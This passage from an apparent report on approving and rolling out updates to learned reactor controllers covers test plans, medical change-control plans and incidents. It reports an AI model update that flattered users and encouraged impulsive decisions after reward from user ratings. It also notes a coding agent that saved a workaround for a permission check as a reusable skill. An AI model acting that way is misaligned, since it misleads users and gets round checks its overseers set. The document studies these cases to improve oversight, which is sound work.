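Staff first freeze the candidate and record it as a possible new baseline. Before they see any results, they write down what counts as a failure. For example, the controller fails if it causes a shutdown that an ordinary control loop would have avoided, leaves power more than 2% from its target for over a minute, or reverses the rod's direction more than 20 times in one upset.

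| Step | What staff do | When they reject the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Prove fixed properties | Use a solver to check rules such as never withdrawing the rod above 105% power | Any rule fails |
| Map the differences | Compare the candidate with both the qualified baseline and the version in service on a million inputs | Staff cannot explain a large difference |
| Repeat old cases | Run a library of 2,000 upsets and list every one that used to work and now fails | Any severe upset appears on the list |
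| Test each type of upset | Run 299 new upsets of each of eight types, such as a pump stopping | Any failure |
| Test ordinary use | Run 2,995 new upsets, mixed in the proportions the reactor meets | Any failure |
| Check the simulator | Replay the past month's real upsets, then repeat the worst simulated ones with different fuel properties and rod strengths | The simulator disagrees with the plant, or a small change in its settings causes a failure |

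Each type of upset needs separate testing because a random mix contains few of the rare types. If one upset in 500 is a pump failure, 2,995 random upsets will include about six. A controller that mishandles one pump failure in ten would handle all six correctly more than half the time. Testing it on 299 pump failures would almost certainly reveal the problem.

The three sets of upsets come to 7,387 simulations, which take about 26 days on one rig and under three days on ten. Using ten rigs leaves most of the month for review and for a trial in parallel with the plant.

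The plan will reject some good versions. If a candidate's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for every type of upset, it has about a 42% chance of failing at least once in the 5,387 new ones. Staff should expect to turn down around five such versions a year. This does little harm while the version in service still performs well, and if the reactor has drifted too far for that version to control it well, staff can switch to an ordinary control loop. They should not keep training new candidates until one happens to pass. They should record every attempt, limit the number of attempts each month, and generate new upsets each time so that nobody can tune a candidate to the test.

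At 50 upsets a year, the 2,995 upsets in the ordinary-use test represent about 60 years of operation. If the university's safety report assumed that the controller would mistakenly withdraw the rod once a month, three months of simulated operation without that mistake would support the assumption at the same confidence level.

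## Approving a range of updates in advance

Passing the test plan shows that a candidate is good enough, but the university still needs permission to install it. Under 50.59, staff would have to justify each month's version separately, and they have no good answer to the question about accident frequency. The alternative is a predetermined change plan, in which the regulator reviews a description of future updates once, together with the tests and limits that will apply to them. The owner may then install any update that stays within the plan. American medical regulators have authorised such plans since 2023. The NRC has proposed something similar only for analysis methods, in the 10 CFR 50.221 programme.

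### How the medical plans work

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019, FDA suggested predetermined change control plans, which let it approve a range of such changes in advance, and Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Both editions recommend the same three parts for a plan, and the 2024 edition explains each in detail.

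The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make it, whether people or software will install it, and whether every device will receive the same version.

The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. Developers must not see the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with the original and the previous version. If a version fails because of the update itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

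In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that does both. In a second scenario, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no agreed way to test predictions.

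The permission covers only what the plan describes. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it needs a new submission. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can lead to seizure of the device or a court injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too. However, FDA does not recommend an expiry date or a maximum number of updates.

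American medical device law limits one way small changes could add up. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA originally authorised. This safeguard is not permanent, because the updated device can become the reference once FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Under 50.59, by contrast, each accepted change becomes part of the safety report that staff use to judge the next one.

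### Automatic and site-specific learning

Under its guidance, FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for the updates and recommends discussing such plans with its reviewers before applying. The guidance does not explain how a manufacturer could test a continuously changing model before each new version reaches patients. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that all AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms did not change in use. A more recent review, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, stresses that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

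The guidance also allows different versions at different sites. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling must describe the version each site uses. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular condition and installs it only at the relevant hospitals. Local learning could similarly suit ten reactors with slightly different cores. Each reactor would need its own set of tests, but a bad update to one would not reach the others.

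### An authorised device and its first results

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, describes an update under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

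The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original validation study. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The net gain of six correct results was not statistically significant. The plan required only that version 2 be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, a condition it easily met.

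Ten points is a wide margin for a device that finds 41% of cases. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, three successive losses of nine points could reduce that figure to 14%. Comparing each version with the original prevents this, as do the fixed minimums of 30% for detecting the disease and 80% for ruling it out, which the company kept from the first study.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how version 2 performs at new hospitals. If the company also tests later versions on these patients, its developers may gradually learn which designs work well for this particular group. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

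Change plans are still uncommon. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found one for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. For 72% of these plans, public documents mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher share for 2024 alone, with 28 plans among 168 devices.

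Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that FDA's public database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of 34 radiology devices with plans. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining, although the confidential plans may do so. All three studies count plans rather than the updates made under them, so they do not show whether the plans help correct drift faster or make devices safer.

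### The European rule on continued learning

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception. A provider of a high-risk system must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

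*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe future changes, and it regards the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies also complains that the definition of a substantial modification is vague. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a vague description of future changes could let a company approve a wide range of them on its own.

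An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43 is in section 5, so it is not delayed, but a conformity assessment checks a system against the delayed requirements in section 2. The rule on continued learning will therefore have little practical effect before the new dates.

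The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes safety components used in supplying electricity, so it could cover a learned controller at a nuclear power plant. The hypothetical controller might fall outside the list because it is for a university's research reactor, which supplies no electricity.

### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on models that developers freeze before use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained in advance and leaves out those that learn in operation. In November 2025 the agency formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess a learned system before it flies and again for each new version,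 but a learning system would need assessment throughout its working life.

This approach fits the way regulators approve aircraft. They approve a defined design, which hundreds of aircraft may share. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, the fleet would soon contain hundreds of designs that no regulator had reviewed.

Freezing a model is a drawback when conditions change, which happens more often in some tasks than in others. A model that recognises runways in camera images can probably stay the same for years because runways change slowly, but a reactor's behaviour can change with each refuelling or experiment.

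The aviation approach differs only partly from medical practice, because most updates under FDA's plans are also frozen versions, as the invented controller's monthly versions would be. Under the aviation approach, the university could keep retraining the controller, but each new version would go through the ordinary approval process for design changes, whereas under a predetermined change plan the regulator would approve the rules and the university would apply them.

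### A draft plan for the invented controller

No American nuclear rule provides for such a plan covering control software, so the university would probably need to get it approved through a licence amendment. The table shows what it might propose. The rod's hardware limits and the separate protection system would stay outside the plan, and no update could alter them.

| Part of the plan | Proposed limit |
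|---|---|
| Permitted data | Records from the 12 named sensor channels, with up-to-date calibration and the core in an approved configuration; all upsets from the baseline's training data stay in the set |
| Architecture | Two hidden layers of 64 units and the same training code; only the 5,057 weights may change |
| Performance floors | All the tests in the existing test plan, plus 299 new upsets without a failure in each of three power ranges: below 10%, 10% to 80%, and above 80% |
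| Total change from the baseline | Rod-speed commands differ by at most 0.1 millimetres per second on average (root-mean-square) over a fixed set of a million inputs, and by at most 0.5 at any one of them |
| Number of updates | 12 installed updates or 18 months, whichever comes first |
| Conditions for a full review | The controller reaches either limit on total change or the limit on updates; staff change a sensor type, the rod or the approved core configurations; the controller causes a shutdown that the simulator did not predict; or four candidates in a row fail |

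Keeping the baseline's upsets in the training data prevents rare events from dropping out as the records get older. Because the architecture is fixed, the same solver, tests and runtime code work for every version. FDA is more permissive about architecture. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the plan for Clarius OB AI, software that measures a fetus in ultrasound images, allows the model architecture to change.

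The plan needs separate floors because an average can hide a failure in a rarely used power range. Suppose 2% of upsets occur below 10% power, and the baseline fails in one upset in 1,000 everywhere. A new version fails in one in 2,000 at higher powers but in one in 50 at low power. Its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00089,

which is better than the baseline's 0.001, although the controller is now 20 times worse at low power. Such a version would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 299 low-power upsets without a failure.

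The limit on total change applies to behaviour, because comparing weights would be misleading when two very different files can encode the same controller. Let f₀(x) be the rod speed that the baseline commands for input x, and fₖ(x) the speed that the kth update commands. Over N fixed inputs, the root-mean-square change is

D = √[ (1/N) Σ (fₖ(x) − f₀(x))² ].

This measure separates a steady trend from random variation. Suppose each update changes the controller by 0.02 millimetres per second from the version before. If every change is in the same direction, D reaches the limit of 0.1 after five updates. If the changes are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and D is about 0.07 after 12 updates.

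D alone could miss a dangerous local change. If a new version differed by 2 millimetres per second, the rod's full speed, on only one input in 1,000, D would be about 0.06 and the version would pass. The separate limit of 0.5 at any single input would catch the change if the fixed set included one of the affected inputs.

The limit on the number of updates is a precaution against gradual harm that the other limits do not measure. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, consider it an open question whether protections that hold for one version survive a long series of varied updates. Their paper is mainly about AI systems that help to improve themselves, which the controller does not do. The limit of 12 is a judgement, and experience might justify a higher one.

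Once a condition for a full review applies, the university may not install further updates. If the condition casts doubt on the current version, staff switch to the ordinary control loop. Otherwise, the university can keep using that version. After the review, the regulator may approve a new baseline. Small changes could still build up over several plans, but the regulator would see the total each time. Some reviews will be false alarms, because good candidates fail the existing test plan about 42% of the time, and any four in a row have about a 3% chance of all failing. The additional tests would raise that chance slightly.

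### Three changes that test the plan

The first case is a routine retraining. In January, the cooling water is colder and the reactor responds slightly differently to the rod. Staff retrain the controller on permitted data. The new version passes every test, D is 0.03, and no command differs by more than 0.2 millimetres per second. The university installs it without asking the NRC.

Suppose this version also ignores power deviations smaller than 0.3%. Adding such a dead-band could require a full evaluation under 50.59, but the plan allows it because the regulator has agreed to judge the controller mainly by how well it holds power, and a 0.3% deviation is acceptable. If the regulator thinks dead-bands matter for some other reason, it has to add a limit on them before approving the plan.

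Next, the university buys a new sensor. FDA's guidance includes a similar case, in which software analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows new smartphone cameras that meet a minimum specification, but a heat-sensing camera requires a new submission. The university could likewise specify the range, response time and accuracy of a replacement neutron detector of the same type. Staff would run the old and new detectors side by side before using the new one's records for training. Without this comparison, a detector that reads 1% low could train the controller to run the reactor 1% too high.

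A sensor that measures something new, such as vibration, would be outside the plan. It would add a thirteenth input and 64 more weights, and none of the baseline's tests would cover its failures. Fibresolve's plan allowed three new inputs, but that software only advises a doctor, who can disregard it. The university could include a new sensor in a later plan once engineers had studied how it fails.

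The third case, a new type of experiment, is the hardest. Researchers want to move a strongly neutron-absorbing sample in and out of the core while the reactor is running. This would not change the controller's weights, so a plan that restricted only updates would not apply. But the reactor would respond differently to the rod, and the tests of the current version did not include a moving absorber. Engineers would also have to recheck the rod's effect on reactivity, because the safety analysis depends on it.

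The draft plan covers this case because it lists the approved core configurations. The experiment is not on the list, so it needs a full review, and staff cannot use its data for retraining in the meantime. During early trials, they would use the ordinary control loop. The list works only if its categories cover the properties that affect the controller. If the list limited a sample's total effect on reactivity but not how fast the sample could move, the experiment might qualify as approved, and the controller would face disturbances it had never been tested against.

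### Timely correction and the limits of foresight

The main argument for advance approval is speed. If each review took six months, a controller trained on winter data would enter service in summer. In Lim and colleagues' heated-loop experiment, a model without updates performed worse than one with tested updates, which suggests that such delays can hurt performance. Advance approval also makes staff set the acceptance criteria before they have a candidate they want to install, so a bad result is harder to explain away.

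Critics reply that the regulator and the owner have to foresee how updates will go wrong. The experiment in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code shows how difficult this can be. A plan for that update would probably have included tests of coding ability and perhaps code security, but not the unrelated questions that revealed the harm. Nobody can list every behaviour that an update might change in a language-model agent.

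This objection is weaker for the controller, because the hardware limits on the rod also apply to unforeseen faults. Regulators could reasonably grant advance approval only if the facility can tolerate the worst that any permitted update could do, including an update that passes every test and is still bad. Under that condition, the controller could have a plan, but a language-model agent that advises operators and plans maintenance on safety equipment probably could not.

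Medical experience is also an incomplete guide to failures that affect many units at once. A faulty update to scan-reading software might reach hundreds of hospitals, but it would usually harm patients one at a time, and doctors would often examine the same scans. Still, *AI in imaging* quotes a standards document's warning that amplified errors in an AI system could cause "large scale harm to patients". FDA asks whether all devices will receive the same update, but it recommends testing how well the device performs, not what would happen if every copy failed on the same day.

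A plan for the ten reactors that share updates would therefore also need to limit how many run the same version. If hospitals can manage with two reactors out of service, the limit should be two, and the central team would have to produce five versions each month. Testing all five on ten rigs would take about two weeks, which is feasible. Versions trained on the same records could still share a fault, so the plan would also have to require tests of how often they fail together.

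## Installing, monitoring and reversing updates

An update can pass its tests, fall within an approved plan and still cause trouble when staff install it. They may load the wrong file, disturb a neighbouring system or run into a fault that the simulator could not reproduce. Installing the update in steps limits the damage done before somebody notices the problem.

### From sign-off to wider release

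Someone who neither trained the candidate nor reports to the person who did has to approve it. For the hypothetical controller, this reviewer should see the results for every candidate trained that month, including those that failed. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a version that passes every test but behaves oddly.

Staff then check that the control computer is running the approved version. They compute the fingerprint from the file on that computer, not from the copy on the server that sent it, and compare the settings and sensor list with the baseline. They also run the 1,000 stored inputs from the daily check.

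Next, the new version runs in parallel with the old one. It receives live signals, but a switch outside the software keeps its commands from reaching the rod. Parallel running reveals crashes, missing signals and large disagreements between the versions. It is a weaker test of control, because the new version's commands don't affect the signals it receives. Suppose the new version withdraws the rod 0.01 millimetres per second too fast. In parallel running, staff would see a tiny disagreement. If the new version were in charge, the same bias could use up 36 of the rod's 40 millimetres of travel in an hour, unless the network reacted to the rising power.

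The new version then takes over on one channel or at one site. Working on one channel at a time carries a risk, because a fault in another channel can then shut down the plant. In April 2009, technicians at Braidwood 2 had put one of the reactor's four protection channels in its tripped state for testing. The reactor normally shuts down when two of the four channels trip, so a trip in any one of the other three would now shut it down, and a momentary spike in one of them did. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, found eight shutdowns between 2007 and July 2012 in which a component failed while a protection channel was tripped for testing.

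A waiting period follows before wider release. A one-week wait can expose installation mistakes and faults in ordinary running, but it adds little evidence about upsets beyond what the simulations gave. At 50 upsets a year, there is a 38% chance that the hypothetical reactor will have none that week. If no more than two of the ten reactors that share updates may run the same version, wider release may mean only one more site.

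### Staggered updates and mixed versions

Changing a system and its backup together can leave staff without the backup when they need it. In February 2007, staff at Browns Ferry 3 put both the primary and secondary controllers of a water-purification system into programming mode at the same time. With neither controller running, the system's outlet valves closed, the water level in the reactor fell and the reactor shut down.

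Staggering avoids this and limits how many units share a new defect, but it also requires old and new versions to work together. Suppose the controller exchanges data with a monitor, a signal filter and an operator display, and all four are due for an update. There are 16 combinations of old and new versions, and staff may have tested only two, all old and all new. If staff always update the four in the same order, only three mixed combinations occur, and staff can test those beforehand.

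Installing an update on only some machines can be very costly. From 27 July 2012, staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code in stages on seven of eight servers, but missed the eighth. The code reused an old switch, which on the missed server still activated a program the firm had stopped using years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, where the switch then also activated the old program.

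For the invented reactors, a sensible compromise is to shut a reactor down, update the components that exchange data at the same time, and stagger updates between reactors. Redundant components should still be updated one at a time. Versions at different sites can also affect one another through pooled training data, so every record should show which version was running.

### The Turkey Point sequencers

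Florida Power & Light installed four computerised load sequencers at its two Turkey Point reactors in 1991. After an accident, a sequencer starts emergency pumps and fans one after another so they do not overload the power supply. Each sequencer could also test itself in a 16-hour cycle and was supposed to abandon the test if a real emergency signal arrived.

NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995) gives the plant owner's account of the defect. On 3 November 1994, while Unit 3 was running at full power, a safety test at Unit 4 sent a signal that should have started a Unit 3 pump, but the pump did not start. During some steps of its own test, the sequencer blocked its start commands, and a real signal ended that test without removing the block. All four sequencers had this defect. With automatic testing on, each was out of action for about five hours in every 16,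 but only for accidents in which the plant kept its outside power supply.

Independent review had not helped because both the designer and the verifier overlooked how the test logic interacted with the rest of the system. Testers had sent real signals during only some kinds of self-test. In *Reply to Notice of Violation*, Goldberg (1995) conceded on the owner's behalf that this extensive testing had created "false confidence".

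A trial on the first sequencer, with automatic self-testing on and emergency signals sent at random times, was the step most likely to catch the defect. The defect blocked a signal from the sequencer's own reactor a quarter of the time, so 11 signals would have had a 96% chance of exposing it. Parallel running would have depended on rare emergencies to expose it. A waiting period would not have helped either, because the owner kept self-testing off for most of the first year. The sequencers worked in three real demands while self-testing was off, but that was no evidence of how they would behave with it on.

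Independent consultants later found a second defect by reviewing the software documentation. The defect could stop containment spray pumps from starting automatically, but only if a signal arrived within a specific 60-millisecond window. If the signal could arrive at any time in two minutes, random testing would have needed about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of hitting that window. Nobody can find such a defect in a neural network by reading its weights.

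The owner estimated that losing all four sequencers would raise the core damage frequency by 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Because the defect was present only about a third of the time, the owner reduced this figure to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and judged the increase insignificant. The first figure is over six times the limit in the NRC's present policy on common-cause failures, under which analysts usually assume that the failure has happened. The owner also relied on operators to start the pumps by hand. In simulator trials of the affected accidents, the slowest crew took three minutes and 15 seconds, while the worst pipe break allowed about four minutes.

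### The shutdown at Hatch

NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the Hatch Unit 2 reactor in Georgia shut down automatically from full power at 14:46 on 7 March after losing its feedwater. The water level fell to about 60 inches below the instruments' zero mark, which was still about 90 inches above the fuel. Emergency pumps then restored the level. The cause was still under investigation when the plant reported the event.

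In *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Krebs (2008) traced a nuclear power plant's shutdown to a software update on a single computer in the plant's business network. That computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the new software synchronised data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The engineer who installed the update did not know this could happen. Other technicians knew that data could flow both ways between the networks but had not yet fixed the problem.

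Krebs, citing a report to the NRC, wrote that safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in the water level. But the NRC's notice shows that the level did drop, so the reset probably disturbed the feedwater supply itself.

Staff could have caught the problem before installation by restarting the updated computer while it was connected to a copy of the control system. A one-way link like PUR-1's would have prevented the shutdown even without that test. Installing the update on one computer first would not have helped, because there was only one. Before they begin parallel running of a learning agent, staff therefore have to prove that its outputs cannot reach the plant.

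### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest answers, and it released the update because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

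OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial's measures also included whether users liked the update, so the trial favoured the behaviour that the new reward encouraged. A longer trial with the same measures could have made the update look even better.

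A reviewer with the power to act on the testers' unease might have stopped the release. Such a reviewer could also stop sound updates, because vague complaints are common and many come to nothing. Instead of stopping this update, the reviewer could have delayed it while staff wrote a test for what bothered the testers.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. It promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when metrics were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on checks more weight, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

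### What to monitor

Staff running the hypothetical controller could monitor its inputs for drift. Testing each of the 12 signals daily, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, would produce at least one false alarm on about 11% of days. Colder cooling water may also trigger an alarm for real drift that requires no action. The check can also miss concept drift, such as the effect of a new sample in the core.

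The agent can be checked against a physics model that predicts the power that should follow from each rod movement. When the two disagree, the physics model may be the one that is wrong, especially after refuelling. They can also agree and both be wrong. For example, if both rely on a detector that reads 2% low, they can agree while the reactor runs at too high a power. Comparing disagreement with input drift helps to identify the cause. If the inputs drift but the two still agree, the drift may only reflect a change of season. Disagreement when the inputs have not drifted suggests that the plant or the physics model has changed.

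Interlock activations are more serious, since each one means the plant reached a limit. But a low count may mean only that the reactor ran for fewer hours, or that the controller now stops just below the limit. Staff should therefore also record how close each upset came to the limit.

Operator overrides can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they may also increase because a new crew is cautious, or decrease because operators have stopped checking. An update to an agent that gives advice could reduce overrides by making bad advice more persuasive. Staff can test for this by inserting known errors during simulator training and counting how many the operators reject.

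### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears in one of every 500 decisions. By the formula for failure-free tests, a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,496.4, or 1,497 independent decisions. The controller, which makes one decision a second, would reach that number in about 25 minutes. An agent that gives 20 maintenance recommendations a day would need 75 days, and a monthly update schedule would have replaced the faulty version twice by then.

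The 25-minute estimate for the controller is too short if the bad decisions are clustered. One bad decision in 500 adds up to about 43 in a six-hour day. If these usually occur together in a 43-second episode that happens at random, once a day on average, staff need to monitor for three days to have the same 95% chance of seeing one. If the fault appears in only one upset in 500, they need about 30 years.

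Reviewers also have to recognise the fault. If they notice only one faulty recommendation in five, they need to review about 7,500 recommendations, which would take just over a year. If they also wrongly object to one sound recommendation in 100, they will raise about 25 false alarms for every real fault they find.

Five sites could collect 1,497 recommendations in 15 days, while one site would take 75 days. About three would be faulty in either case, but more sites would be exposed to them. A waiting period should therefore specify a number of decisions or upsets as well as days, and staff should not count quiet hours as evidence about upsets.

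### What a reversal leaves behind

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes versioned activity logs and hooks for rolling back actions among an agent's basic components. These help to restore software, but the rest of the system may have changed since the old version last ran.

The agent's memory may still contain the bad version's conclusions. The controller's 60-second average clears at each start-up, but a language-model agent may keep notes for months. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that stores a workaround for a permission check as a reusable skill. The agent can keep using the skill after the original input is gone, and a model trained on its work may learn the same workaround. One repair method they cite, MemTX, records where each memory came from and what depends on it, so staff can trace the effects of a bad entry.

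After a rollback, training on data recorded under the faulty controller can bring the fault back. If that controller ran for ten of the year's 240 operating days, about 4% of a 12-month training set was recorded while it ran. Those records would influence the next 12 monthly versions unless staff removed them. Removing them all could discard a rare upset, so staff should keep such events and correct any misleading labels. They should also check the surrogate and any other model trained on the same data.

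The plant has also changed since the old version last ran. The fuel has aged, operators may have moved the heavy rods, and the light rod may be near the end of its travel. Weights that worked in March may therefore work poorly in May. Staff should test the old version against the current plant before they reinstall it, and use the ordinary control loop in the meantime.

Operators may also have adapted to the new version. If it corrected small power deviations by itself, they may have stopped watching for them, and a supervisor may have changed the written procedure to match. In a notice issued after several events, the NRC warned about "improper integration of software-based digital systems into operating practices". Staff therefore need a briefing and the old procedure when they return to an old version. A reversal also cannot undo what people have already done on an agent's advice, such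 as skipping maintenance or following GPT-4o's encouragement.

### Records, reports and authority

Power reactors must keep corrective-action records, which describe a problem, its cause and how staff fixed it. Staff at Turkey Point closed one too early. Months before the defect's discovery in November 1994, another pump had failed to start after an unintended emergency signal. Staff could not reproduce the failure and blamed an intermittent fault. Once they knew about the defect, they could reproduce the failure at will on a simulator. NRC inspectors also found that the owner's response to an earlier notice about a similar problem at another plant had been "narrow in scope".

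With monthly updates, staff may also use the fact that the failed version is no longer in service as an excuse to close a record. They should save that version's weights, inputs and memory as they were at the time of the event, then replay the event on that version and its replacement. A replay can reproduce every command from the controller exactly, but it may be impossible for a hosted model that the supplier has withdrawn.

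Operators of American power reactors must notify the NRC of certain events within hours and send a written report later. Turkey Point's owner reported the defect on the day it was discovered, and Hatch's operator reported the shutdown in just over two and a half hours, before anyone had established the cause. Because first reports are made so quickly, they may be incomplete. Turkey Point's owner revised its written account in February 1995, and Plunkett (1995) forwarded another version in July. Research reactors have separate reporting requirements in their technical specifications. If staff reverse a bad update before it breaks a limit, they might not have to report it under any of these rules, so the university's change plan should require a report of every reversal.

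The operator on shift should be able to switch off the learned controller immediately, without consulting the team that trained it. The ordinary control loop is ready to take over, and an unnecessary switch does little harm. Switching the learned controller back on should require permission. After the Turkey Point discovery, the owner switched off self-testing on all four sequencers and attached tags that forbade anyone to move the switches without the plant supervisor's approval.

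Reinstalling an older learned version is itself an update, so it needs an independent sign-off and a check of the installed file. The central team for the ten reactors may tell every site to stop using a version, but it should not be able to install a replacement remotely at all of them, since the same access could spread a bad file. Each site also needs a written rule for when to stop. At Browns Ferry, the staff kept troubleshooting after they saw that the system was not responding as they expected.
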